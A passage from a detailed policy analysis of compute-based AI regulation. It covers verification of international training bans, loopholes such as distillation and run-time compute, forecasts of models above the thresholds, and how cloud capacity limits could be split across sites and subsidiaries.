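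Inspectors could instead calculate an upper bound from the register, but this would only work for small clusters or high limits. At full speed, 5,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in just over two days, so inspectors who visited monthly could miss a dozen banned runs. Scher and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring at declared sites. Inspectors would work there with tamper-proof cameras and power and network sensors, and rerun some declared jobs. If they still could not rule out banned work, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

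Another option is to connect the chips with slow cables, since conventional training needs far more communication between chips than inference does. That protection may not last, because Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari also rates network limits built into chips as speculative.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than Ansari about declared sites, where they expect continuous monitoring to be enough. The two assessments are compatible, because Koopmanschap and Barten can fall back on cutting the power, whereas Ansari asks which tools could verify work while the chips keep running. Cutting the power is reliable, but it also prevents the owner from using the chips for permitted work.

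New chips look easier to track. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow chips from a few factories to declared sites, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection.

### Finding undeclared clusters

Registers and site visits cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the part of enforcement that would fail first as limits get lower. The table sets their assessment of sites that nobody has tried to disguise against the time such sites would need, at 40% utilisation, to reach the proposed bans:

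| H100s at the site | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 293 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 293 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | A cooling plant too large for the building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
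| 100,000 | Very large building and power supply | 7 hours | 3 days | 293 days |

A ban at 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce than one at 10^24. A developer would need about 80,000 H100s, which use as much power as a small city, to break the 10^27 ban within a year. Breaking the 10^24 ban in the same time would take about 80 H100s, which would have cost some $2.5 million in 2025 and would fit in a shipping container.

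The evidence for the detection limit comes from only one open study, in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts, the power used by about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the study did not involve owners who were hiding their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state makes the effort.

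Sales records would help trace chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, though it has identified the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

Scher and colleagues answer the objection about secret sites by proposing to combine sales and electricity records, interviews with data-centre technicians, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspicious sites. They reject tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their reply is convincing for large sites, which need many staff and suppliers who might talk, but weaker for a container with 80 chips. MIRI concedes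 that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and says it gave little weight to ease of monitoring when it chose the figures.

### Ordinary research, ageing figures and withdrawal

The MIRI limits would affect much ordinary research. A university would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, which a model with 1 billion parameters reaches after 1.7 trillion training tokens. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000, based on MIRI's estimate that 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The owners of small clusters might also have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely, even if they use them only for weather forecasting.

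Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo some useful AI, but say that people could keep using existing models and that the coalition could exempt work on medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, even above 10^24 FLOP. Their main argument is that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the restrictions. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller could reasonably find them excessive. A commenter on MIRI's post warned that policymakers might dismiss a limit so far below those in EU and Californian law, and the team answered that it had concentrated on safety analysis. Miotti's and Aguirre's limits largely avoid this problem because they require no training licence below 10^25 FLOP.

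All the figures would also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues would try to stop this trend by banning research into better training methods. The head of the coalition's technical body could also lower a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the lower limit would remain only if both the United States and China agreed.

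Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the limit regularly. The panel would lower it when a new model matched earlier ones on a broad set of tests with less computation, leaving a large margin because such tests are imprecise. Revising the limit is much less intrusive than banning research, but each reduction requires inspectors to find smaller clusters. If a regime relied on revision alone, the clusters would eventually be too small for any known method to detect.

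A country could also withdraw from the agreement. The MIRI draft allows declared clusters of any size, so a country with 100,000 H100s in one place could withdraw and reach 10^27 FLOP in under ten months. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them, which might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because they think inspectors can monitor the chips and because running existing models is valuable. They suggest, as an optional safeguard, that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently. Ansari rates off-switches built into chips as needing research, and expects many governments to refuse to let anyone else turn off their hardware.

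## What a limit on training compute leaves out

The bans in these draft agreements, like the duties in the EU and state laws, depend on how many operations went into one model. Two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that can improve a model without a matching rise in its counted training compute: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, enlarging a trained model, and using extra computation when the model runs. They estimate how much training compute each technique saves and suggest how lawmakers could account for it. They warn that the estimates are rough because they come from experiments that researchers ran for other purposes. The experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and many used models far smaller than those the laws cover.

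### Further training by a second company

The state laws may miss a model that passes 10^26 FLOP only when two companies' training is added together, as in the earlier example of 9 × 10^25 FLOP followed by 2 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos would add later training to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one round or several. The later training in the example is 22% of the original, so it would count.

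They derive the 15% from the scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, with an exponent of about 0.15. The measured error has a standard deviation of about 1%, so they look for a drop of 2%, which is unlikely to be chance:

compute needed = 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up. On the same curve, one third more compute, the figure in the EU guidelines, corresponds to a drop in error of about 4%.

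Both figures concern general ability, and a company can improve particular skills with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite UL2R, a method that continues a model's training with a different mix of objectives, which greatly improved results on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Counting every such adaptation would be unworkable, though, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone at the end of 2024. At the other extreme, Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam may have taken three quarters as much compute as the model's pre-training, so a second company doing similar work would exceed either limit.

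Under the EU guidelines, the second company in the example would have no provider duties, because it added less than a third of the original training compute. A drafter could settle the question the state laws leave open by stating that a model's total includes the training of any weights it started from, no matter who trained them, and that the duties fall on the company that takes the total past the limit. Small adaptations of a model just below the limit would need an exemption, and 15% is a reasonable starting point. The second company also needs to know how much compute the original training used, so the text should require developers to state that figure when they publish or license weights.

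### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, a new model (the student) trains on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Two related methods come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, the student begins by imitating a teacher but can later surpass it, and in reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier system to train a new one faster. In a 2018 experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, a kickstarted system needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch, and it finished with 42.2% higher performance.

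How much compute distillation saves depends on what the distilled model is compared with. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. For a regulator, it is more useful to compare a distilled model with an ordinary model that performs equally well than with its own teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos plot data from MiniLLM, a 2023 study by Gu and colleagues, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute.

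Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a reduction in training compute of up to tenfold, partly because distilled models can be ten times smaller than their teachers and should therefore need ten times less compute. That follows only if both models train on the same number of tokens, so tenfold is better treated as a high estimate than as a typical one.

Suppose a teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. A student with 30 billion parameters then trains on 5.6 trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 FLOP. The teacher generated 500 billion of those tokens.

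| What the rule counts | Student's total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student's training | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | no | no |
| Also the generation of the teacher's outputs | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | no | no |
| Also the teacher's training | 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP | yes | yes |

Under the EU guidelines, the total is the figure in the middle row if the teacher's outputs are private and the top row if they are public. The state laws mention neither the teacher nor its outputs, so the total under them could be either figure.

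Generating the teacher's outputs can take more compute than training the student on them. Generating a token takes 2 operations per teacher parameter, and training on it takes 6 per student parameter, so generation takes more whenever the teacher has over three times as many parameters as the student. If the teacher had generated all 5.6 trillion tokens, generation alone would have taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to put the student over the EU threshold even without counting the teacher's training.

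Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The first is to cover every student whose teacher is above the limit, which would cover the model in the example everywhere. The second is to lower the limit tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. With the outputs included, the student would exceed the lowered EU limit but not the US one.

A rule that covered every student model would be too broad, because it would include a tiny phone model trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers. Public text also contains the outputs of many large models, so a developer might not know that its model had a teacher. A workable rule would count the teacher's compute only where the developer deliberately trains on the teacher's outputs and they make up more than a stated share of the data. New York's original bill set a threshold based on cost, at $5 million,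 but the legislature later dropped the clause.

A developer might also train a teacher above the limit, never release it, and sell only the student. California would still cover that developer, because its definition of a frontier developer depends on training rather than release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites an analysis concluding that the EU AI Act applies to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would operate in practice.

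### Enlarging a trained model

A developer can also add parameters to a trained model and continue training. The enlarged model improves faster than a new model of the same size, because part of it is already trained. Wang and colleagues (2023), whose results Pistillo and Villalobos cite, started from trained models half as large as the ones they wanted. This saved 44.7% of the training compute for BERT-Base and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium, both small language models. Across the studies Pistillo and Villalobos collected, the saving ranged from 20% to 76%.

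A rule can miss the compute used to train the smaller model. The EU guidelines require the provider to include it in the total, and the state laws' clause on later modifications probably does too if the same developer trained both models. In one comparison, training the smaller model took only 1% of the total compute, so leaving it out would have changed little.

A limit on training compute also leaves out the compute that enlargement saves. If enlargement halves the compute, a developer can use 8 × 10^25 FLOP to build a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch. No law counts the difference, because no chip performed those operations. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore halve the limits for enlarged models, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU, or cut them to a fifth to allow for the largest savings.

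This remedy seems hardly worth the trouble. A 20% saving in compute is smaller than the 30% error the European Commission accepts in a provider's estimate. If efficiency triples each year, developers gain as much from better methods in about eight months as they would from halving the compute. The regulator would also have to find out how each developer initialised its model. It would be simpler to count the smaller model's training and account for the saving when revising the limit for everyone.

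### Extra computation when the model runs

A finished model often does better if it can compute for longer. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or generate many answers from which software picks the best. In data from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), sampling the same model repeatedly, with a thousandfold increase in run-time compute, improved results on a coding benchmark about as much as increasing training compute a hundredfold or more.

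Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for tasks in general, using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and coding the gains continue, and using 10^5 to 10^6 times more computation per request can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

Ansari finds nothing about run-time computation in the EU threshold, the 2023 executive order or the UK's emerging approach. The state definitions also count only training compute. The EU comes closest to covering the gap, because the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on its capabilities.

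Pistillo and Villalobos would count run-time computation by converting any amount above the normal level into the training compute it replaces. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations at run time. If a developer ran such a model at 10^14, the thousandfold increase would count as a hundredfold increase in training compute, and the law would treat the model as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a similar measure, which it describes as imperfect: a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. Weights of 1 for training and two thirds for run time would give the same exchange rate as in this example.

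Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that developers would exploit the gap on a large scale, because every request becomes more expensive. Their reasoning applies to a company with millions of users, but less so to someone who needs a few difficult answers. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 operations per token. If that increased a thousandfold, a 1,000-token answer would take 10^17 operations, or about four minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation.

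The run-time figure for a conversion rule is also hard to identify. The developer fixes the training total once, but users can choose a different amount of computation for every question, and anyone who downloads the weights can choose any amount. It would be more practical to leave run-time computation out of the total and require developers to test each model at the highest setting they offer, and at a higher one if they plan to publish the weights.

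Regulators could also monitor the use of models directly. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and finds that 15 build on technology already in commercial use. But that result assumes a cooperative provider, and no method was adequate against a technically capable state that runs the models itself. Checking individual requests would intrude more on users' privacy than checking training runs would.

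### The same ability for less compute each year

Even if a law counted all of this correctly, a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of it.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, one of which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its estimate by tracking the least compute any model has needed to reach each of several benchmark levels.

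Much of the spread comes from limited data. Developers rarely publish their training compute, benchmarks soon become too easy, and a trend line may be based on only a few models. Some estimates assume that all companies' methods are equally good at any given time. One critic calculated that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning.

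The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today:

| Years from now | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

The cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier examples needs 293 days to train today's model at 40% utilisation. After three years, it would need 11 days if efficiency triples each year, or 33 hours if efficiency grows sixfold each year. A developer that stayed just below an unchanged limit of 10^26 FLOP could by then train a model that would require 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at today's efficiency, or 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP with the faster gains.

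Small training runs may benefit less than the table suggests. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If many improvements work like this, part of the measured progress comes from building larger models, and a developer with little compute cannot get all of it.

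A newer flagship model can also take less compute to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the decrease partly to OpenAI shifting effort to post-training. The comparison covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The EU guidelines don't count exploratory research or failed experiments, so a company that uses more compute to find an efficient training method can report a smaller total.

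The difference could decide whether a law applies. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that is right and GPT-5 took less, GPT-5 is below the 10^26 limit in the state laws. But the estimate is imprecise, and if it is too low by a factor of two, both models could be above the limit.

### How many models the limits will cover

While better methods let developers do more below a fixed limit, bigger budgets carry more models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many, in four steps:

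1. They project the world's total AI computation, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3-fold, the growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023, and 3.4-fold, from a forecast based on chip production and investment.
2. They assume that 40% of it goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divide that share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest receive about 90%, and the largest alone receives between 5% and 50%.
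4. They draw models at random until each size group has used up its share, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

The table gives the median number of models above each limit, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

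Kumar and Manning also ran their method for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. This is limited support for the method, because they had fitted it to data from the same years. The forecast also relies on a database of notable models, which leaves out many lesser-known ones. On the other hand, the count will include some models that the EU would not regulate, such as those available only in China.

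Later counts are roughly in line with the forecast for the EU threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, none released after mid-2025. That is about halfway between the forecast's 23 models for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts only two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though eight others have no numerical estimate. It rates only 9 of the 33 entries as high-precision and names 22 more models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP.

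The largest models seem to have grown more slowly than the forecast implies. The median forecast is two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval from zero to five. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, and it used hardly more compute than Grok-3 did in February 2025. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute used, so this is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

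Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. It relies on much the same data as Kumar and Manning, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If either forecast is right, regulators who keep their current limits will need many more staff or will have to reduce the duties for the less capable models above the limit.

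### Ways to keep a limit up to date

Most of the texts that set a limit let someone revise it, but the two trends call for opposite revisions. A regulator worried about a particular danger, such as help with building a weapon, should lower the limit as the compute needed for that ability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) takes this view and warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A regulator that wants to watch the most advanced models should raise the limit as training runs grow. The EU definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the limit. A law should state its aim so that officials know whether to raise or lower the limit.

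A relative limit would rise automatically as developers train models with more compute. It might cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing. They suggest fixing the reference model at the start of each quarter so that developers would know the limit in advance.

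However, one very large training run could shift a relative limit abruptly. Epoch AI estimates that the largest model before Grok-3 took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the limit would have been a tenth of that, 5.0 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised the limit to 4.6 × 10^25, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) would no longer have been covered, even though it would have been no less capable. The regulator would also need an accurate figure for the largest model, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

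An efficiency-adjusted limit uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 came close to this. It would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature replaced that wording with a plain number before passing the bill.

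An adjusted limit would deal with enlargement, better data and better algorithms, whichever of them a developer used, but it is hard to decide how large the adjustment should be. If Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 times a year held for three years, the total gain would be between 8-fold and 125,000-fold, and a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to between 1.3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^20 FLOP. No legislature could write the upper rate into a formula, but an expert panel like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could make smaller reductions case by case.

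Capability tests avoid the conversion because they measure what a model can do, regardless of whether its developer distilled it, enlarged it or gave it more time to compute. But they come too late to prevent a training run, and developers can tune a model to do well on known benchmarks. Testers also have to specify how much run-time computation the model may use. The tests work best alongside a count of operations. The count can identify most large models in advance, and the tests find smaller models it misses.

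### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

These fixes would not resolve Sara Hooker's doubt that training compute tracks risk at all. Ansari quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly asked whether a law should be based on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter adds that a threshold encourages companies to keep their models below it without making them less dangerous.

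Some evidence supports the critics. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' more efficient methods. *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute no longer determines capability among the most advanced models.

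Other evidence suggests that the proxy is still useful. Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores and compared the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V2, for example, was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. An error of that size is tolerable for telling the largest models from those a hundred times smaller, but it is too large to justify treating models at 0.9 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP differently on grounds of danger. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, because extra run-time computation may change the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores.

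Defenders of compute limits largely accept these facts. Pistillo and Villalobos call training compute an imprecise proxy and, like Heim and Koessler, want to use it only as a first filter. Ansari criticises thresholds for ignoring what happens after training but still considers them a necessary preliminary screen. None of them claims that a model is safe because it is below the limit.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what happens when a developer crosses the limit. If the developer has to send a notice and run tests, a harmless model above the limit means some paperwork, and the tests can show that it needs no further attention. The argument for using compute as a first filter does not apply to a ban on training, because there will be no finished model to test. A ban has to be justified by the claim that using that much compute is itself too risky to allow, which is how MIRI defends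 its limit of 10^24 FLOP.

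## What a limit on computing capacity leaves out

Most of the techniques that weaken a training-compute limit don't affect a capacity limit. A regulator can calculate capacity from a list of chips and their datasheets, which stay the same whether a developer distils a model, enlarges one or trains one from scratch. The drafter still has to decide how long the chips may run, which sites and customers to count together, what unit to use and whom to exempt.

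### How long the chips may run

The table shows what a group of H100s just under each of three limits can do with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. The first limit is from the November 2026 US rule, the second is the computing speed at which Aguirre would start requiring licences, and the third is from the 2023 executive order.

| Limit | H100s just under it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Total after nine months |
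|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million aggregate TPP | 757 | 39 days | 386 days | 10.6 years | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,011 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last column is there because Epoch AI expects training runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot change its methods during the run. Each extra month of training adds computation but means starting earlier, with older methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the value of a run of T years is proportional to T × 3^(−T), which is highest when the run lasts about 11 months. With a sixfold gain each year, the best length is just under seven months.

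In practice, the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP keeps a single 16-bit run below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but this protection is fairly weak. With 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the nine-month total doubles to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer can also start its next run from the weights of the last one, so the model's total keeps growing while the methods improve.

A cap on accumulated use would deal with both long runs and repeated ones. The natural unit is the TPP-hour, which is aggregate TPP multiplied by the number of hours a customer has the chips. A drafter could set the limit at "12 million aggregate TPP at any time, or 26 billion TPP-hours in any period of 12 months". The second figure equals about three months of use at the full permitted speed, or 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A provider could calculate a customer's TPP-hours from its billing records. The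 12 months can start on any date, so the count would not reset every January.

The drawback is that the cap would also apply to customers who use a few chips all year. A company that runs a chatbot on 300 H100s has less than half the permitted speed but uses about 42 billion TPP-hours a year. For a customer whose chips run constantly, the cap is equivalent to a much lower capacity limit of 187 H100s.

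### Training spread over several sites

Slow connections are the main obstacle to training one model at several sites. Sending a 72-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes about 19 minutes. If the sites had to exchange that much data after every training batch, as in conventional training, their chips would be idle nearly all the time.

Newer methods reduce the traffic. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. In the meantime, the copies become slightly different. Another approach divides the model, so each machine holds only some of the parameters and passes intermediate results to the next.

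*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that combine several of their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The large companies are much further ahead. Several frontier models, including a version of Google's Gemini, were trained on chips in more than one data centre. Companies often do this to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that a company could build smaller data centres near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare and train one frontier model across all of them.

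Internet projects have published larger models each year, but they remain small by comparison. The compute figures below come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens and assume dense models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | anyone |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP | approved participants |
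| Consilience | 40 billion | still in training in early 2026 | – | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | – | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens | anyone |

*Agora* (2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, which took 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and a small set belonging to the operator. On average, the whole network did as much useful arithmetic as 19 H100s in one building at 40% utilisation. That comparison combines the effects of slow chips, slow connections and machines that dropped out, so it does not show how much distance alone reduced efficiency.

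*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that its model is substantially larger than earlier models trained on globally distributed computers and scores about as well as comparable models trained in single data centres. The comparison is rough because the models differed in their data, training recipes and number of tokens. It also covers only the quality of the finished model, not the computing time lost to slow connections.

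Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. Its comparison does not include Covenant-72B, but that model would be about as far behind if trained on a trillion tokens. A group of H100s just under the limit of 12 million aggregate TPP could do as much training as that in 17 days. For now, a regulator has more reason to worry about a few large, connected data centres than about thousands of home computers. But Epoch AI warns that many proposals for regulating AI depend on internet training staying far behind.

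The 2023 order applied its limit to single sites, so it would have missed some combined data centres. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, a site needs about 140 megawatts to reach the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Ten 100-megawatt sites would have held about 710,000 H100s and had seven times that capacity in total, but their owner would have had no site to report. Sites of a few hundred megawatts, as in Epoch AI's scenario, would each have exceeded the limit.

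The November 2026 rule adds together the computing power of linked sites, but it counts only the power that goes to restricted companies. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve those companies from the rest. It is also unclear whether the definition of linked sites includes facilities that only copy each other's files. A clearer test would count "all chips that a customer can use for the same job, wherever they are". This would include chips joined by slow connections as well as fast ones, and exclude sites that only keep backups. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement similarly counts chips as one group if they work on a job together.

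A limit on computing capacity needs an extra clause to cover volunteer networks, because each participant owns only a few chips and nobody owns the whole cluster. The clause could place the duty to report on whoever organises the training run. Looking for whoever holds the finished model may not help, since *Agora* describes a design in which no participant ever has the complete weights.

A US limit, however it is worded, also leaves out chips that US law does not reach. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an analysis of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Even if Colossus 2 had the capacity of only 100,000 H100s, 7% would be nine times the limit for remote access.

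### Capacity divided among companies

Suppose four subsidiaries of one Chinese group each rent 250 H100s from the same data centre abroad. Each has access to about 4 million aggregate TPP, or almost 16 million between them. All four are restricted, because BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) applies the restrictions according to where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The November rule doesn't specify whether to add the four subsidiaries' TPP together, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect operators to measure aggregate TPP across their entire customer base.

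The case for adding is much stronger for subsidiaries than for unrelated companies, because a parent can tell its subsidiaries to work on one model. A drafter could write that a company's capacity "includes the capacity available to any company that it controls, that controls it or that has the same controller". California already adds up the revenue of affiliates in a similar way. Each form of division requires different information:

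| How the capacity is divided | What to add together | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Among subsidiaries | Capacity of all companies under common control | The group, and company registers where these list owners |
| Through resellers | Capacity by final user instead of direct customer | The reseller |
| Among several providers | Every rental by the same user | Only the user |

To identify subsidiaries, a provider has to trace its customers' ownership and keep checking it, because a Singaporean customer can become restricted mid-contract if a Chinese company buys it. Company registers help less in countries that do not publish owners' names.

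The US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is one model for dealing with resellers. An exporter must list every intended remote user located in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is there. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to unlisted users, unless BIS allows it. The regulator therefore learns the final users' names before the chips leave the United States. But the list can quickly go out of date because cloud customers change every day.

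The hardest case is a customer who divides its computing among several providers. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders of chips dealt with a similar problem by requiring buyers to tell BIS when their deliveries from all suppliers reached 26.9 million aggregate TPP in a calendar year. Suppliers also had to notify BIS before shipments of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, which gave BIS some means of checking the buyer's count.

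A rental limit could copy both parts, but restricted companies outside the United States would have little reason to report honestly. Alternatively, every provider could report its restricted customers to a central register, along with their parent companies, the total TPP they rent and the dates. Reporting would have to start well below the limit. If it started at a tenth of the limit, the register would include every rental of 76 H100s or more. Providers may not want competitors to see their customer lists, so only the regulator should see the combined totals.

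The law would also have to specify which provider needs the licence. If a customer rents 700 H100s from one provider and later 100 from another, the second rental takes its aggregate TPP above 12 million. The second provider does not know about the first rental, and under the November rule the licence requirement depends on what the provider knows. A workable clause would place the requirement on "the provider whose rental takes the total above the limit, once the regulator has informed it". Without a register, a duty to add up rentals at different providers would have little effect.

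### Memory, connections and software

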